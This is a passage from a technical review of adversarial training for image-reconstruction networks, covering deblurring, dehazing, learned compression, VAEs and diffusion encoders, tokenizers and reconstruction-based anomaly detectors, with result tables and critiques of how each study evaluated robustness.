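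| Network | Ordinary training, 5 steps | Ordinary training, 20 steps | Adversarial training, 5 steps | Adversarial training, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 11.41 | 7.58 | 24.50 | 21.58 |
| Baseline | 10.15 | 7.85 | 15.47 | 12.24 |
| NAFNet | 10.27 | 5.95 | 15.76 | 12.73 |
| Intermediate | 6.02 | 5.72 | 24.02 | 20.15 |
| Intermediate + ReLU | 13.87 | 10.29 | 23.91 | 21.84 |

The last two networks are variants that combine parts of Baseline and NAFNet. Under 20-step attacks, adversarial training cut Restormer's squared error by a factor of 25, but Baseline's by a factor of less than three. It also raised Baseline's clean error to about 1.6 times its original level. Even Restormer remained vulnerable, since its error under attack was still about seven times its clean error. Agnihotri and colleagues also describe the images from the adversarially trained networks as considerably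 blurred.

The true worst-case errors are probably larger than those in the table. After adversarial training, Restormer's PSNR was 23.50 dB under a 10-step attack and 21.58 dB under a 20-step attack, so adding steps still made the attack stronger. FGSM training can produce networks that resist only short attacks, and no result here shows where the decline in PSNR would stop.

The ranking of networks under a weak attack can reverse under a stronger one. One test used CosPGD, a version of PGD that gives less weight to pixels that are already badly wrong, with a budget of about 2/255. After one step, the ordinarily trained Intermediate network had a PSNR of 25.14 dB and Baseline had 21.38 dB. After five steps, Intermediate had fallen to 8.56 dB and Baseline only to 16.99 dB.

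### Removing haze

Vasilescu, Neacșu and Faur (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing*, started from three pretrained networks that remove haze from outdoor photographs. Their most effective method inserted a linear layer after each transformer block and trained only these layers, using PGD images with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Another version added λ times the distance between the outputs for the clean and the attacked image to the ordinary loss on clean images. The table shows the PSNR in decibels for the smallest network, DehazeFormer-T.

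| Fine-tuning | Clean | Attack, 1/255 | Attack, 4/255 | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.71 | 16.26 | 13.35 | 32.65 |
| Attacked images | 31.48 | 26.54 | 19.44 | 31.21 |
| Output distance, λ = 1 | 30.92 | 26.47 | 19.80 | 30.71 |
| Output distance, λ = 0.5 | 32.19 | 23.48 | 16.69 | 31.78 |
| Output distance, λ = 0.1 | 33.65 | 17.06 | 13.73 | 32.58 |

Fine-tuning on attacked images reduced the squared error under attack at 1/255 by a factor of about 11 and raised the error on clean images by a factor of 1.7. If every image had exactly the average PSNR, the fine-tuned network would have the lower mean error if attacks affected more than about 1.3% of images. The other two networks gained 10.3 and 8.9 dB under attack but lost 3.3 and 3.7 dB on clean images.

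The improvement extended to attacks four times as large as those used in training, but not to every kind of attack. When the attacker could change only one pixel, by any amount, the fine-tuned network had a larger error than the original. The attack increased its error by less, but the difference was too small to offset its higher error on clean inputs. The fine-tuned network also did worse under ordinary Gaussian noise, at 31.21 dB compared with 33.01 dB for the original.

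It is hard to judge how close these attacks came to the worst case. Vasilescu and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps, and their attack maximises the sum of absolute errors, whereas PSNR depends on squared errors. An attack on the squared error could have produced lower PSNR values for every network in the table.

### Image compression

Codecs are the closest of these networks to ordinary autoencoders, since they have both a learned encoder and a learned decoder and should return the image they receive. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, attacked eight kinds of learned codec by maximising the change in the output. Almost invisible input changes produced output changes whose squared size was about 10 to 110 times that of the input change, depending on the codec and its training loss. The codecs tended to suppress random noise of the same size.

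*Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* reports that, before adversarial training, an attack raised a codec's rate–distortion cost from 1.095 to 74.05, a factor of 68. After training, the clean cost was 1.69 and the attacked cost was 3.316, about twice as high. This codec had been the most vulnerable of six to attacks on image quality, and less vulnerable codecs would probably have gained less from the training. PGD used 40 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. It maximised the clean-target loss, but the training algorithm does not specify whether the codec had to reconstruct the attacked image or the original.

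The same paper reports another codec trained against attacks that inflate the file size. Its loss, which combines file size and image quality, fell from 3.813 to 0.556 on attacked images but rose from 0.434 to 0.583 on clean ones. Clean images are also within the attack budget and have the higher loss, so 0.556 can't be the worst case. The PGD attack maximised file size alone, and it improved image quality enough to lower the combined loss. Training may well have reduced the worst-case loss, but measuring this would require an attack on the combined loss.

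Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, argue that adversarial training may only move the regions of high error rather than remove them, but they do not test an adversarially trained codec. The deblurring and compression results are evidence against the simplest version of this argument, in which the high-error inputs move elsewhere within the same attack budget. Both studies ran new attacks on the trained networks, and a competent attack should have found such inputs. The inputs could still have moved beyond the budget or to places that the attack misses.

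Current codecs still need some defence. When Liang and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD on five undefended codecs, with a budget of 16/255, the average PSNR was 9.90 dB. Their defence does not change the codec's weights. Before storing an image, the encoder adjusts it with one signed gradient step that lowers the error between the reconstruction and the image it received, which is FGSM in reverse. The encoder can do this because, unlike a classifier, it already has the correct output, which is the image it received. With this defence, the average PSNR rose to 24.58 and 25.00 dB under two attacks designed to get around it. No direct comparison with adversarial training shows which approach works better. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing learned codecs, does not count adversarial training as a defence, though users can add adversarially trained codecs as separate models.

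### When the clean error falls

A few results show better performance on unmodified inputs, as Vu's may have. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Video Compression with Ensembles* (2024) added FGSM perturbations to the training video frames and reports better rate–distortion performance. The algorithm overwrites each frame with its attacked version, so the attacked frame appears to be both the input and the target. The paper cites an earlier interpretation of FGSM training as smoothing a network's predictions around the training data. Smoother predictions could help on new, unattacked videos.

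Vasilescu and colleagues also tested the dehazing networks on images unlike their training data. On 50 satellite images from the RICE-I dataset, fine-tuning raised the clean PSNR of DehazeFormer-T from 21.64 to 22.24 dB and that of the larger DehazeFormer-B from 21.86 to 22.47 dB. On outdoor photographs similar to the training data, fine-tuning had lowered the clean PSNR of both. One would expect this pattern if ordinary training had fitted the networks too closely to one kind of photograph.

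The third network, MB-TaylorFormer, instead lost 3.29 dB on the same satellite images, and all three networks lost between 0.29 and 1.03 dB on 50 drone images from another dataset. The experiment also had no control in which the inserted layers trained on clean images for the same time, so we can't tell whether the attacks or the extra training produced the two gains.

*Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* trains a pretrained codec further by alternating updates on clean and attacked images. The codec's loss on clean images rose despite the many additional updates on clean data, probably because it was already close to its minimum and further training could do little to lower it.

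Chen and Ma have the best evidence that adversarial training can fix weaknesses that matter even without an attacker. They compressed an image 50 times in a row, as can happen when people repeatedly edit and share it. The image accumulated visible damage with an ordinarily trained codec, but not with one retrained on attacked images. Repeated compression feeds small errors back into the codec, although nobody chooses those errors to cause harm. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* recommends using attacks to test reliability under stress for a similar reason.

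### Averages can hide the worst images

Most of these studies report averages over the test images, and average PSNR is particularly insensitive to a few very bad images because it averages the logarithms of the errors. Suppose nine images have a squared error of 0.001 per pixel, or 30 dB, and the tenth has an error of 0.1, or 10 dB. The mean PSNR is 28 dB, only 2 dB lower than if all ten images were good, but the mean squared error is 11 times as high.

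The size of the test set also matters. A random sample of 50 images has a 39% chance of including at least one from the worst 1%. For a sample of 24, the size of the Kodak set that Liang and colleagues used, the chance is 21%. The 1,111 GoPro images would include about 11 from the worst 1%. Raj and colleagues had 10,000 test digits and 40,000 held-out faces, enough to estimate the 99th percentile well, but their robustness measure averages the errors under attack.

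An experimenter could find out what happens in the tail by recording the clean and attacked errors of every test image under both kinds of training and comparing them image by image. The comparison should include the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum, and it should cover several training runs because one unlucky run can change the maximum considerably. It should also follow the images with the largest errors before training. If their errors fall but other images now have the largest errors, the weak spots have moved. On a network small enough for QUGA, the experimenter could also check the maximum error over the whole region, including inputs that neither the test set nor the attack reached.

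## Does it work for variational autoencoders?

For every number in the code, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the network then draws that number at random:

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · n,

where n is standard Gaussian noise. Training minimises the reconstruction error averaged over the noise, plus a weighted Kullback–Leibler (KL) term that pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution. For one code number, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It grows without limit as σ approaches 0, so the network can reduce the noise but can't remove it.

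Experiments since 2020 show that adversarial training makes a VAE's encoder much less sensitive to small input changes, though it usually raises the error on clean inputs slightly. Few measured reconstruction error under attack, and some tested the trained encoders only with weak attacks.

### Attacking a random code

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so even a single input can have an arbitrarily large error if the draw is extreme enough. The natural replacement for the worst-case error is the expected error, averaged over the noise, at the worst input in the ball. (Certificates for VAEs instead exclude a small probability of extreme draws.)

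The simplest attack sets n to zero and treats the mean code as the only code. For a linear decoder, the expected squared error is the error of the mean code plus

σ₁²‖d₁‖² + … + σₖ²‖dₖ‖²,

where dⱼ is the change in the output when code number j rises by 1. An attack on the mean code ignores this sum, so it can't find inputs that make the encoder much less certain.

Suppose the two-number autoencoder adds noise with σ = 0.1 to its code, except near the corner (1.1, 0.4), where σ rises to 0.5. A mean-code attack on the clean-target loss still ends at (1.1, 0.6) or (0.9, 0.4). The expected error at those points is 0.0596 + 0.01 = 0.0696, but at (1.1, 0.4) it is 0.0404 + 0.25 = 0.2904, about four times as high.

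The alternative is to draw codes at random during the attack and average the gradients. One draw per step gives the right gradient on average, but PGD uses only the sign of each component. If a component has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across draws, a single draw has the correct sign 54% of the time, and the average of 100 draws does 84% of the time. The final score also needs fresh draws, because the search may have found an input that is bad only for the draws it used.

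The amount of noise depends on the weight λ of the KL term. If a change of 1 in a code number moves the output by a distance of 1, the best σ² is λ/(λ + 2). With λ = 1, σ is 0.58. Autoencoders for image generators use far smaller weights, such as the 10⁻⁶ in *RoAR-VAE* (2026). Under the same assumption, that weight gives a σ of 0.0007, so the mean code and a random code are almost the same on ordinary inputs.

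*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) argues that a VAE's sampling noise makes it harder to attack, because the noise forces similar images to have similar codes and similar codes to have similar outputs. A VAE with almost no noise would lose much of this protection.

### Training the encoder to keep codes together

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, traced the vulnerability mainly to the encoder. The VAE loss depends on the encoder's output only at the training inputs, so it leaves the codes of all other inputs unconstrained. Their method, the smooth encoder, uses PGD to find the input in the ball whose code distribution is furthest from that of x. The attack measures this with the Wasserstein distance. For Gaussians with independent coordinates, its square is

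‖μ(x′) − μ(x)‖² + ‖σ(x′) − σ(x)‖²,

so the attack covers changes in σ as well as in μ. Training adds a penalty on a regularised version of this distance to the ordinary VAE loss. The decoder never receives the attacked code, and its gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) uses a similar penalty, but with the KL divergence between the two distributions. A shift of Δ in the mean gives a divergence of about Δ²/(2σ²), so the penalty for the same shift is larger when the encoder is more certain.

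Cemgil and colleagues tested the encoders by training a linear classifier on the mean codes and attacking the classifier. Their follow-up, *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), gives results for ColorMNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits. PGD with ε = 0.2 cut a plain VAE's accuracy on digits from 93.8% to 0%. A smooth encoder trained at ε = 0.2 fell only from 95.7% to 87.3%, but one trained at ε = 0.1 fell to 1.8%, so the protection hardly extended to attacks larger than those used in training.

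On CelebA faces, a plain VAE's accuracy under attack was 0% on all 17 yes-or-no tasks, while the smooth encoder's ranged from 0.6% for lipstick to 86.5% for baldness. These results need careful interpretation because only about 2% of CelebA faces are bald, so a classifier that always answers "not bald" is right about 98% of the time, and no attack can change its answer. For smiling, gender and lipstick, where the labels are much closer to even, the smooth encoder's accuracy under attack was about 1%.

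Cemgil and colleagues also ran the control that most of the image-reconstruction studies lacked, replacing the PGD inputs with randomly changed ones. Robustness improved only a little, so searching for bad inputs matters, at least for the stability of the code, and extra variety in the data doesn't explain the gain from PGD.

Clean error rose only slightly. On ColorMNIST, the follow-up reports a mean squared error of 1,369.2 for the plain VAE, 1,372.5 for the smooth encoder trained at ε = 0.1 (0.2% higher) and 1,374.9 for the one trained at ε = 0.2 (0.4% higher). Training the smooth encoders took about four times as long. Neither paper reports the reconstruction error under attack.

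### What happens to attacked reconstructions

Some of the missing evidence is in the supplement to Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues' NeurIPS 2022 paper, *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary with Deterministic Autoencoders*. They reimplemented the smooth encoder as a baseline and attacked it by maximising the output displacement within an ℓ2 budget. One of their tables compares each attacked image with its own reconstruction, so it is a perceptual counterpart of the perturbed-target loss. Similarity is measured with MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales and equals 1 for identical images. The attacked columns are for a budget of 5.

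| Dataset | Plain VAE, clean | Smooth encoder, clean | Plain VAE, attacked | Smooth encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| SVHN | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Adversarial training improved the reconstructions of attacked images on all four datasets and made those of clean images slightly worse. The tests used 100 images per dataset. The attack did not target the similarity measure in the table, so the worst reconstructions within the attack budget may be less similar than the table shows.

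Saseendran and colleagues attribute the higher similarity to adversarial training, but their table includes a model trained without any attacks that reached a similarity of 0.59 on attacked MNIST images. That model, the autoencoding VAE from Cemgil's follow-up, trains its encoder on images that its own decoder generates.

Saseendran and colleagues' model is not a VAE because its encoder is deterministic, although training adds Gaussian noise to the codes before decoding them. Training also uses FGSM to search for the input whose code is furthest from the original code, and extra loss terms keep the clean and attacked codes close and strongly correlated. The reconstruction loss uses only clean inputs.

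The supplement also reports a version trained on MNIST with PGD instead of FGSM. In the table below, the targeted attack is designed to make an image's code match that of another image, so lower similarity between the reconstruction and that other image is better. The untargeted attack maximises the change in the output, so higher similarity between the clean and attacked reconstructions is better. The two attack columns give the MS-SSIM for ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, and lower is better.

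| Model | FID | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 43.21 | 0.64 / 0.27 / 0.08 | 0.55 / 0.78 / 0.89 |
| Smooth encoder | 47.34 | 0.90 / 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.49 / 0.62 / 0.68 |
| Deterministic, FGSM training | 39.37 | 0.92 / 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.38 / 0.47 / 0.60 |
| Deterministic, PGD training | 39.10 | 0.93 / 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.46 / 0.58 |

PGD doubled the computing time and changed no similarity by more than 0.02. FID differed by 0.27, less than the variation of 0.9 that the supplement gives for repeated runs of the FGSM version, so PGD had no clear advantage over FGSM here. The table omits the deterministic model without attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the lead over the VAEs came from adversarial training.

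### Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion run a diffusion model on the codes of an autoencoder. To edit a photograph, the generator first encodes it, so an attacker can target the encoder. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) found that PGD was much less effective when it altered the codes directly instead of exploiting the encoder.

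*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* applies adversarial training to this encoder to produce SRL-VAE. PGD maximises the squared error plus LPIPS between the original image and the reconstruction of the attacked one, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on the perturbation. The decoder stays fixed, and the encoder trains for 5,000 steps on 100,000 images. A penalty keeps the new encoder's codes close to those of the original, because the diffusion model was trained on the original codes.

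The clean PSNR rose from 23.68 to 24.46 dB on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and from 23.53 to 24.48 dB on ImageNet. If every image improved by the average amount, the squared error fell by about 16% on COCO and 20% on ImageNet. LPIPS, where lower is better, rose by 0.01 on each dataset. The paper presents SRL-VAE as improving both fidelity and robustness, but fidelity improved as measured by PSNR and worsened as measured by LPIPS.

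The higher PSNR and slightly worse LPIPS may also have nothing to do with the attacks. Autoencoders for image generators usually train on a mixture of losses. *RoAR-VAE*, for example, combines absolute error, LPIPS, the KL term and a discriminator's loss in its first stage. A network trained on such a mixture hasn't reached its lowest possible squared error, so further training that gives squared error more weight can raise the PSNR and slightly worsen LPIPS. The paper has no control trained for the same 5,000 steps on unmodified images, which would separate the effect of the attacks from that of the further training.

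The robustness tests used images altered by Nightshade, so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong content, and photographs altered by PhotoGuard, so that attempts to edit them fail. SRL-VAE reduced the effect of both. However, the paper doesn't say whether the perturbations were recomputed for the new encoder. If they were made for the old one, the tests only show resistance to transferred attacks.

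Such perturbations can fail merely because the encoder has changed. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tests for this by retraining an encoder on images with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) to output the original encoder's codes for the clean images. If a protective perturbation stops working on the retrained encoder, it was probably fitted too closely to the original. The noise-trained encoder would make a good second control for SRL-VAE.

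The SRL-VAE paper scores attacked reconstructions only for PhotoGuard images. It doesn't search for the trained network's worst reconstruction error, so that error is unknown. A new search would have to deal with the vanishing gradients that made attacks on NVAE look weaker than they were.

The smooth encoder used PGD in the training loop five years before SRL-VAE, so the SRL-VAE paper is wrong to claim the first use of adversarial training for VAEs. The NeurIPS paper is a weaker precedent because its model is deterministic, but it credits the smooth encoder with bringing adversarial training to VAEs. Compared with these papers, SRL-VAE seems new in attacking the reconstruction loss instead of a distance between codes, and in doing so on the autoencoder of a large image generator.

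### Image tokenizers in 2026

Newer papers often call these autoencoders "tokenizers", and "robust" can then mean tolerant of errors in the codes. *RoAR-VAE* trains its network to recover images from randomly corrupted codes. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces the KL term with a loss that makes the codes tolerate errors from the diffusion model. Neither method trains on attacked images.

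Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, do. A discrete tokenizer replaces each part of the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and the decoder sees only the chosen entries, or tokens. The researchers trained just the encoder, for one pass through ImageNet, to minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ⁰(x)‖²,

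where hᵢ is the encoder's output for token i before rounding, and hᵢ⁰ is that of the original encoder. A 10-step version of PGD supplied the attacked images by pushing the outputs as far as possible from their clean values.

The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier that uses one of these tokenizers, UniTok. The code attack has the same objective as the attack used in training but runs for 100 steps. AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks that targets the classifier's answer. Both attacks have a budget of 4/255.

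| Training budget | Clean | Code attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 62.5% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 53.0% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 44.2% | 23.6% |

Adversarial training clearly helped, but the code attack makes the improvement look much larger than it was. With a training budget of 4/255, the encoder lost almost no accuracy under the code attack, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 10.5%. Some accuracies under the code attack are higher than the clean ones, perhaps because the tests used different images.

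Results for a second tokenizer, TiTok, show that the code attack can miss changes in the code. After TiTok was trained at 8/255, the attack changed an average of 0.0 of the 128 tokens per ImageNet image at a budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack with the same budget, accuracy on ten ImageNet classes fell from 89.6% to 48.8%. The classifier receives only the tokens, so AutoAttack must have changed some of them. Because the decoder also receives only the tokens, an evaluator who relied on the code attack would wrongly conclude that no perturbation of this size could alter the reconstruction. Bhagwatkar and colleagues show example reconstructions but give no reconstruction errors.

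### Attacks on the encoder's uncertainty

*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) protects photographs from AI editing by attacking σ, the VAE encoder output that mean-code attacks ignore. Across five image generators' encoders, σ was on average about eight times as sensitive to input changes as μ. The perturbation therefore maximises the sum of the σ values, so that random noise swamps the image's code. It also weakens the signal that steers the diffusion model towards the user's text prompt.

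The codes of the protected and original images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.65 with earlier protections and close to zero with VOID. Using the mean code instead of a randomly sampled one should block much of the added noise, but not the part of the attack aimed at the diffusion model.

Qiu and colleagues also tested an opponent who retrains both the autoencoder and the diffusion model to reproduce the protected images. A high FID here means that the protection still works. The best earlier protection had reached an average FID of 113 across several editing methods, against models that had not been retrained. VOID still reached 247 against the retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5, or 219 when an added KL term pulled σ back towards its normal range. The edited images remained badly blurred after about two hours of retraining on a large GPU.

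This retraining used fixed perturbations, whereas adversarial training would compute new ones as the encoder changed. VOID's main experiments don't include SRL-VAE, so it remains unclear whether SRL-VAE's encoder would withstand an attack on σ. The smooth encoder would be a good candidate for the same test because its penalty explicitly covers σ.

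## What does it do to anomaly detectors that rely on reconstruction error?

These detectors use an autoencoder trained only on normal data and flag any input whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold τ. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) distinguishes false positive attacks, which make a normal input look anomalous, from false negative attacks, which make an anomaly look normal. In a factory, the first could cause good parts to be scrapped and the second could let defective ones through. PGD can perform both attacks because it can either raise or lower the reconstruction error.

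Adversarial training on normal data prepares the network only for the first attack, and it may make the second easier. The detector works only if the network reconstructs anomalies badly. A network that copied every input perfectly would have a worst-case error of zero and would detect no anomalies.

### Two overlapping error distributions

Suppose the errors follow bell curves, with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 for normal inputs and mean 8 and standard deviation 2 for anomalies, and the threshold τ is 6. The table compares this detector with three alternatives that have the same threshold and standard deviations. AUC is the probability, in percent, that a random anomaly has a larger error than a random normal input. Guessing gives 50, and a value below 50 means anomalies usually have the smaller errors.

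| Case | Mean error, normal | Mean error, anomalies | False alarms | Missed anomalies | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4 | 8 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 96.3 |
| Original network, attack shifts every error by 1.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 30.9% | 40.1% | 67.3 |
| Network with lower errors everywhere | 3 | 5 | 0.1% | 69.1% | 81.4 |
| Network that reconstructs anomalies worse | 4 | 10 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 99.6 |

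The network with lower errors is a better autoencoder but a worse detector. Lowering τ to 5 would bring its false alarms back to 2.3%, but it would still miss half of the anomalies. Detection gets worse when the errors of anomalies fall so much that the two curves overlap more. If training instead halved every error, an engineer could halve τ and the detector would work as well as before.

Anomalies can have low reconstruction error even without an attack. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) studies training sets that contain some anomalies. Errors fell much faster for normal images at first, but after a few hundred epochs they were falling faster for anomalies. Bouman and Heskes found an extreme case, in which points far from the data have zero error. A detector ranks an anomaly at such a point as at least as normal as every training example. They warn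 that attackers could exploit these regions.

The training target also matters. If a normal picture has a faint scratch δ within the attack budget, ideal training with perturbed targets would make the network copy the scratch, with zero error, while clean targets would make it remove the scratch, leaving an error of ‖δ‖². Clean targets therefore seem better for detection, although an attacker's perturbation of the same length would produce the same error as the scratch.

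### ARAE: adversarial training to improve detection

Early work on adversarial training for anomaly detectors aimed more at better detection than at security. *ARAE* (Salehi, Arya and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem that an autoencoder can learn generic features, such as pen strokes, and then reconstruct anomalies too. For example, a denoising autoencoder trained only on the digit 8 could reconstruct a 1 perfectly.

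ARAE uses PGD to push the code of each input x as far as possible, then trains the network on the attacked input x′ to minimise

‖x − f(x′)‖² + 0.1 · ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖²,

where E is the encoder. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other datasets. The second term pulls codes together, so the code of an anomaly tends to land near normal codes and the decoder returns something that looks normal. The first term stops the codes from merging completely. When Salehi and colleagues gave a 1 to the network that had trained on 8s, it returned an 8, which made the error large.

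The next table gives the AUC on unattacked images. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each class in turn served as the normal one.

| Dataset | ARAE | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.6 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (five of the ten classes) | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Head CT, haemorrhage | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Brain MRI, tumour | 97.0 | 95.6 |

The medical results are the least certain. Training used 90% of the normal scans, which left about ten for each test. The AUC is the share of anomalies with a larger error than a given normal scan, averaged over those ten or so scans, so a single scan can change it by up to about ten points. ARAE's leads of 3.2 and 1.4 points could easily depend on which scans were in the test.

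The ablations on MNIST give a better idea of what the attack contributed.

| Changes to the training inputs | Mean AUC over ten digits | AUC for digit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.9 | 89.1 |
| PGD on the reconstruction loss | 96.4 | 91.2 |
| PGD on the code (ARAE) | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Attacks on the code with ℓ∞, ℓ2, rotation and shift budgets | 97.5 | 95.6 |

Adversarial training improved detection about three times as much when the attack targeted the code as when it targeted the reconstruction. Salehi and colleagues suggest that the decoder nearly inverts the encoder, so it can cancel out a change in the code, and training on the reconstruction alone may leave the code unstable. Part of the gain over noise may come from PGD making larger changes rather than searching for harmful ones, since PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.2 and the noise added at most 0.1.

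Salehi and colleagues also attacked the reconstruction error of the normal test images, but not of the anomalies, for one digit, the 8. With ε = 0.05, ARAE's AUC was 86, compared with 56 for LSA, a detector that adds a probability model of the codes. With ε = 0.1, the AUCs were 76 and 17.

The ARAE paper gives only indirect evidence on false negatives. Its test started from random noise and repeatedly changed the image to lower its reconstruction error. With ARAE, the resulting shapes looked much more like an 8, the normal class, than the denoising autoencoder's did. ARAE may therefore have fewer low-error inputs that look nothing like the normal class, but an attacker would start from a real anomaly, which could be closer to such an input than random noise is.

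### Attacking normal inputs and anomalies together

In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) attacked every test image, raising the reconstruction error of normal images and lowering that of anomalies. On MNIST, with an attack budget of 25/255 (about 0.1), the AUC of their own implementation of ARAE fell from 96.5 to 13.3.

They also applied ordinary adversarial training to a plain autoencoder, using only normal images and running PGD on the perturbed-target loss. The table gives the AUC on MNIST, with their own defence, PrincipaLS, in the last row.

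| Training | No attack | Both attacked | Only normal images attacked | Only anomalies attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 5.1 | 16.7 | 93.9 |
| Adversarial | 96.1 | 35.7 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Adversarial, with PrincipaLS | 97.3 | 70.6 | 90.5 | 88.1 |

Adversarial training hardly affected detection when there was no attack. It made normal images much harder to push over the threshold, but it made anomalies easier to disguise, lowering the AUC in the last column from 93.9 to 75.3. When the attacker could change both normal images and anomalies, the detector still did worse than guessing.

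For a linear autoencoder attacked with an ℓ2 budget of ε, the last two columns would be equal. The attacker can raise the distance between an input and its reconstruction by exactly ε, or lower it by ε until it reaches zero, and adding ε to every normal distance changes the ranking in the same way as subtracting ε from every anomalous one. The ordinary network's columns are far apart, at 16.7 and 93.9, which suggests that its normal images have weak spots nearby where the error rises sharply. After adversarial training the columns are almost equal, at 74.5 and 75.3. Fashion-MNIST shows the same pattern, with 28.4 and 78.8 before adversarial training and 65.6 and 67.7 after. This fits the idea that adversarial training removes weak spots around normal data.

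Anomalies became easier to disguise, which weak spots don't explain. Lo and colleagues think the network overfitted to attacked normal images because it had no others to train on. Alternatively, the training may have smoothed the network and given the attacker more useful gradients. In that case, the original 93.9 would partly reflect a weak attack.

The benefit of adversarial training also shrank on harder tasks. When both normal and anomalous images were attacked, it raised the AUC from 8.8 to 36.8 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 3.2 to 5.3 on MVTec AD, which contains product photographs with real manufacturing defects. When the digits 0 and 2 both counted as normal, the AUC on MNIST rose only from 5.1 to 5.2. Under perturbations transferred from another network, the AUC was lower after adversarial training (69.1) than before (79.0).

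An evaluator using a different attack could easily have missed most of this. On MNIST, PGD on the clean-target loss left the adversarially trained network's AUC at 86.3, and PGD on the code left it at 91.4. The detector's score compares the reconstruction with the image it receives, so only PGD on the perturbed-target loss attacks that score.

PrincipaLS adds a step between the encoder and the decoder that replaces the code with a combination of a few patterns learned from the normal class, first across channels and then across positions in the image. The decoder then tends to return an image of the normal class, whatever the input. With the digit 0 as the normal class, both attacked anomalies and attacked normal images had larger errors than after adversarial training alone, but the errors of the anomalies rose more, which improved detection.

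### Later detectors train on artificial anomalies

Newer methods outperform both ARAE and PrincipaLS, largely by adding artificial anomalies to adversarial training. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez et al., 2025) creates them by rotating normal images, cutting and pasting pieces, or blurring them heavily. It discards any that a separate model classifies as normal, then trains its detector, COBRA, on attacked versions of the normal images and the remaining anomalies. On MVTec AD under 1,000-step PGD with ε = 2/255, COBRA reached an AUC of 75.1, compared with 24.4 for PrincipaLS and 30.1 for ZARND, the detector from *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025). Without the artificial anomalies, COBRA's AUC under attack fell to 10.8.

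*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) distorts only a small part of the main object, so the training data also include the exact position of each defect. With ε = 8/255, its detector's average AUC over eight datasets was 89.3 without an attack and 74.1 with one, compared with 68.4 and 11.4 for PrincipaLS. On head CT scans, its AUC was 97.3 without an attack and 90.4 with one.

COBRA and PatchGuard don't use reconstruction error. COBRA compares an image's features with those of the training images, and PatchGuard classifies each image patch as normal or anomalous. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) also scores patches, using features from a large pretrained image model. These results are evidence for training on both groups, but not for the robustness of autoencoders.

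Nafez and colleagues also added adversarial training to older detectors. One was ReContrast, which trains only on normal images and which they group with methods that expect normal images to reconstruct well and anomalies badly. On MVTec AD, adversarial training raised its AUC under attack only from 0.0 to 5.1 and lowered its clean AUC from 99.5 to 93.8. Combining adversarial training with artificial anomalies isn't sufficient for robustness either. DRAEM already trained on artificial anomalies, and adversarial training raised its AUC under attack only from 5.1 to 19.2, while its clean AUC fell from 98.0 to 83.0.

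### Detectors of AI-generated images

For detectors of AI-generated pictures, the suspicious sign is a small reconstruction error, not a large one. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, published in April, tested three of them:

- DIRE runs the image through a diffusion model to noise and back, then gives a map of the pixel differences to a classifier.
- LaRE² encodes the image, adds noise to the code and measures how badly a diffusion model predicts that noise. Its classifier uses both the resulting error map and the image.
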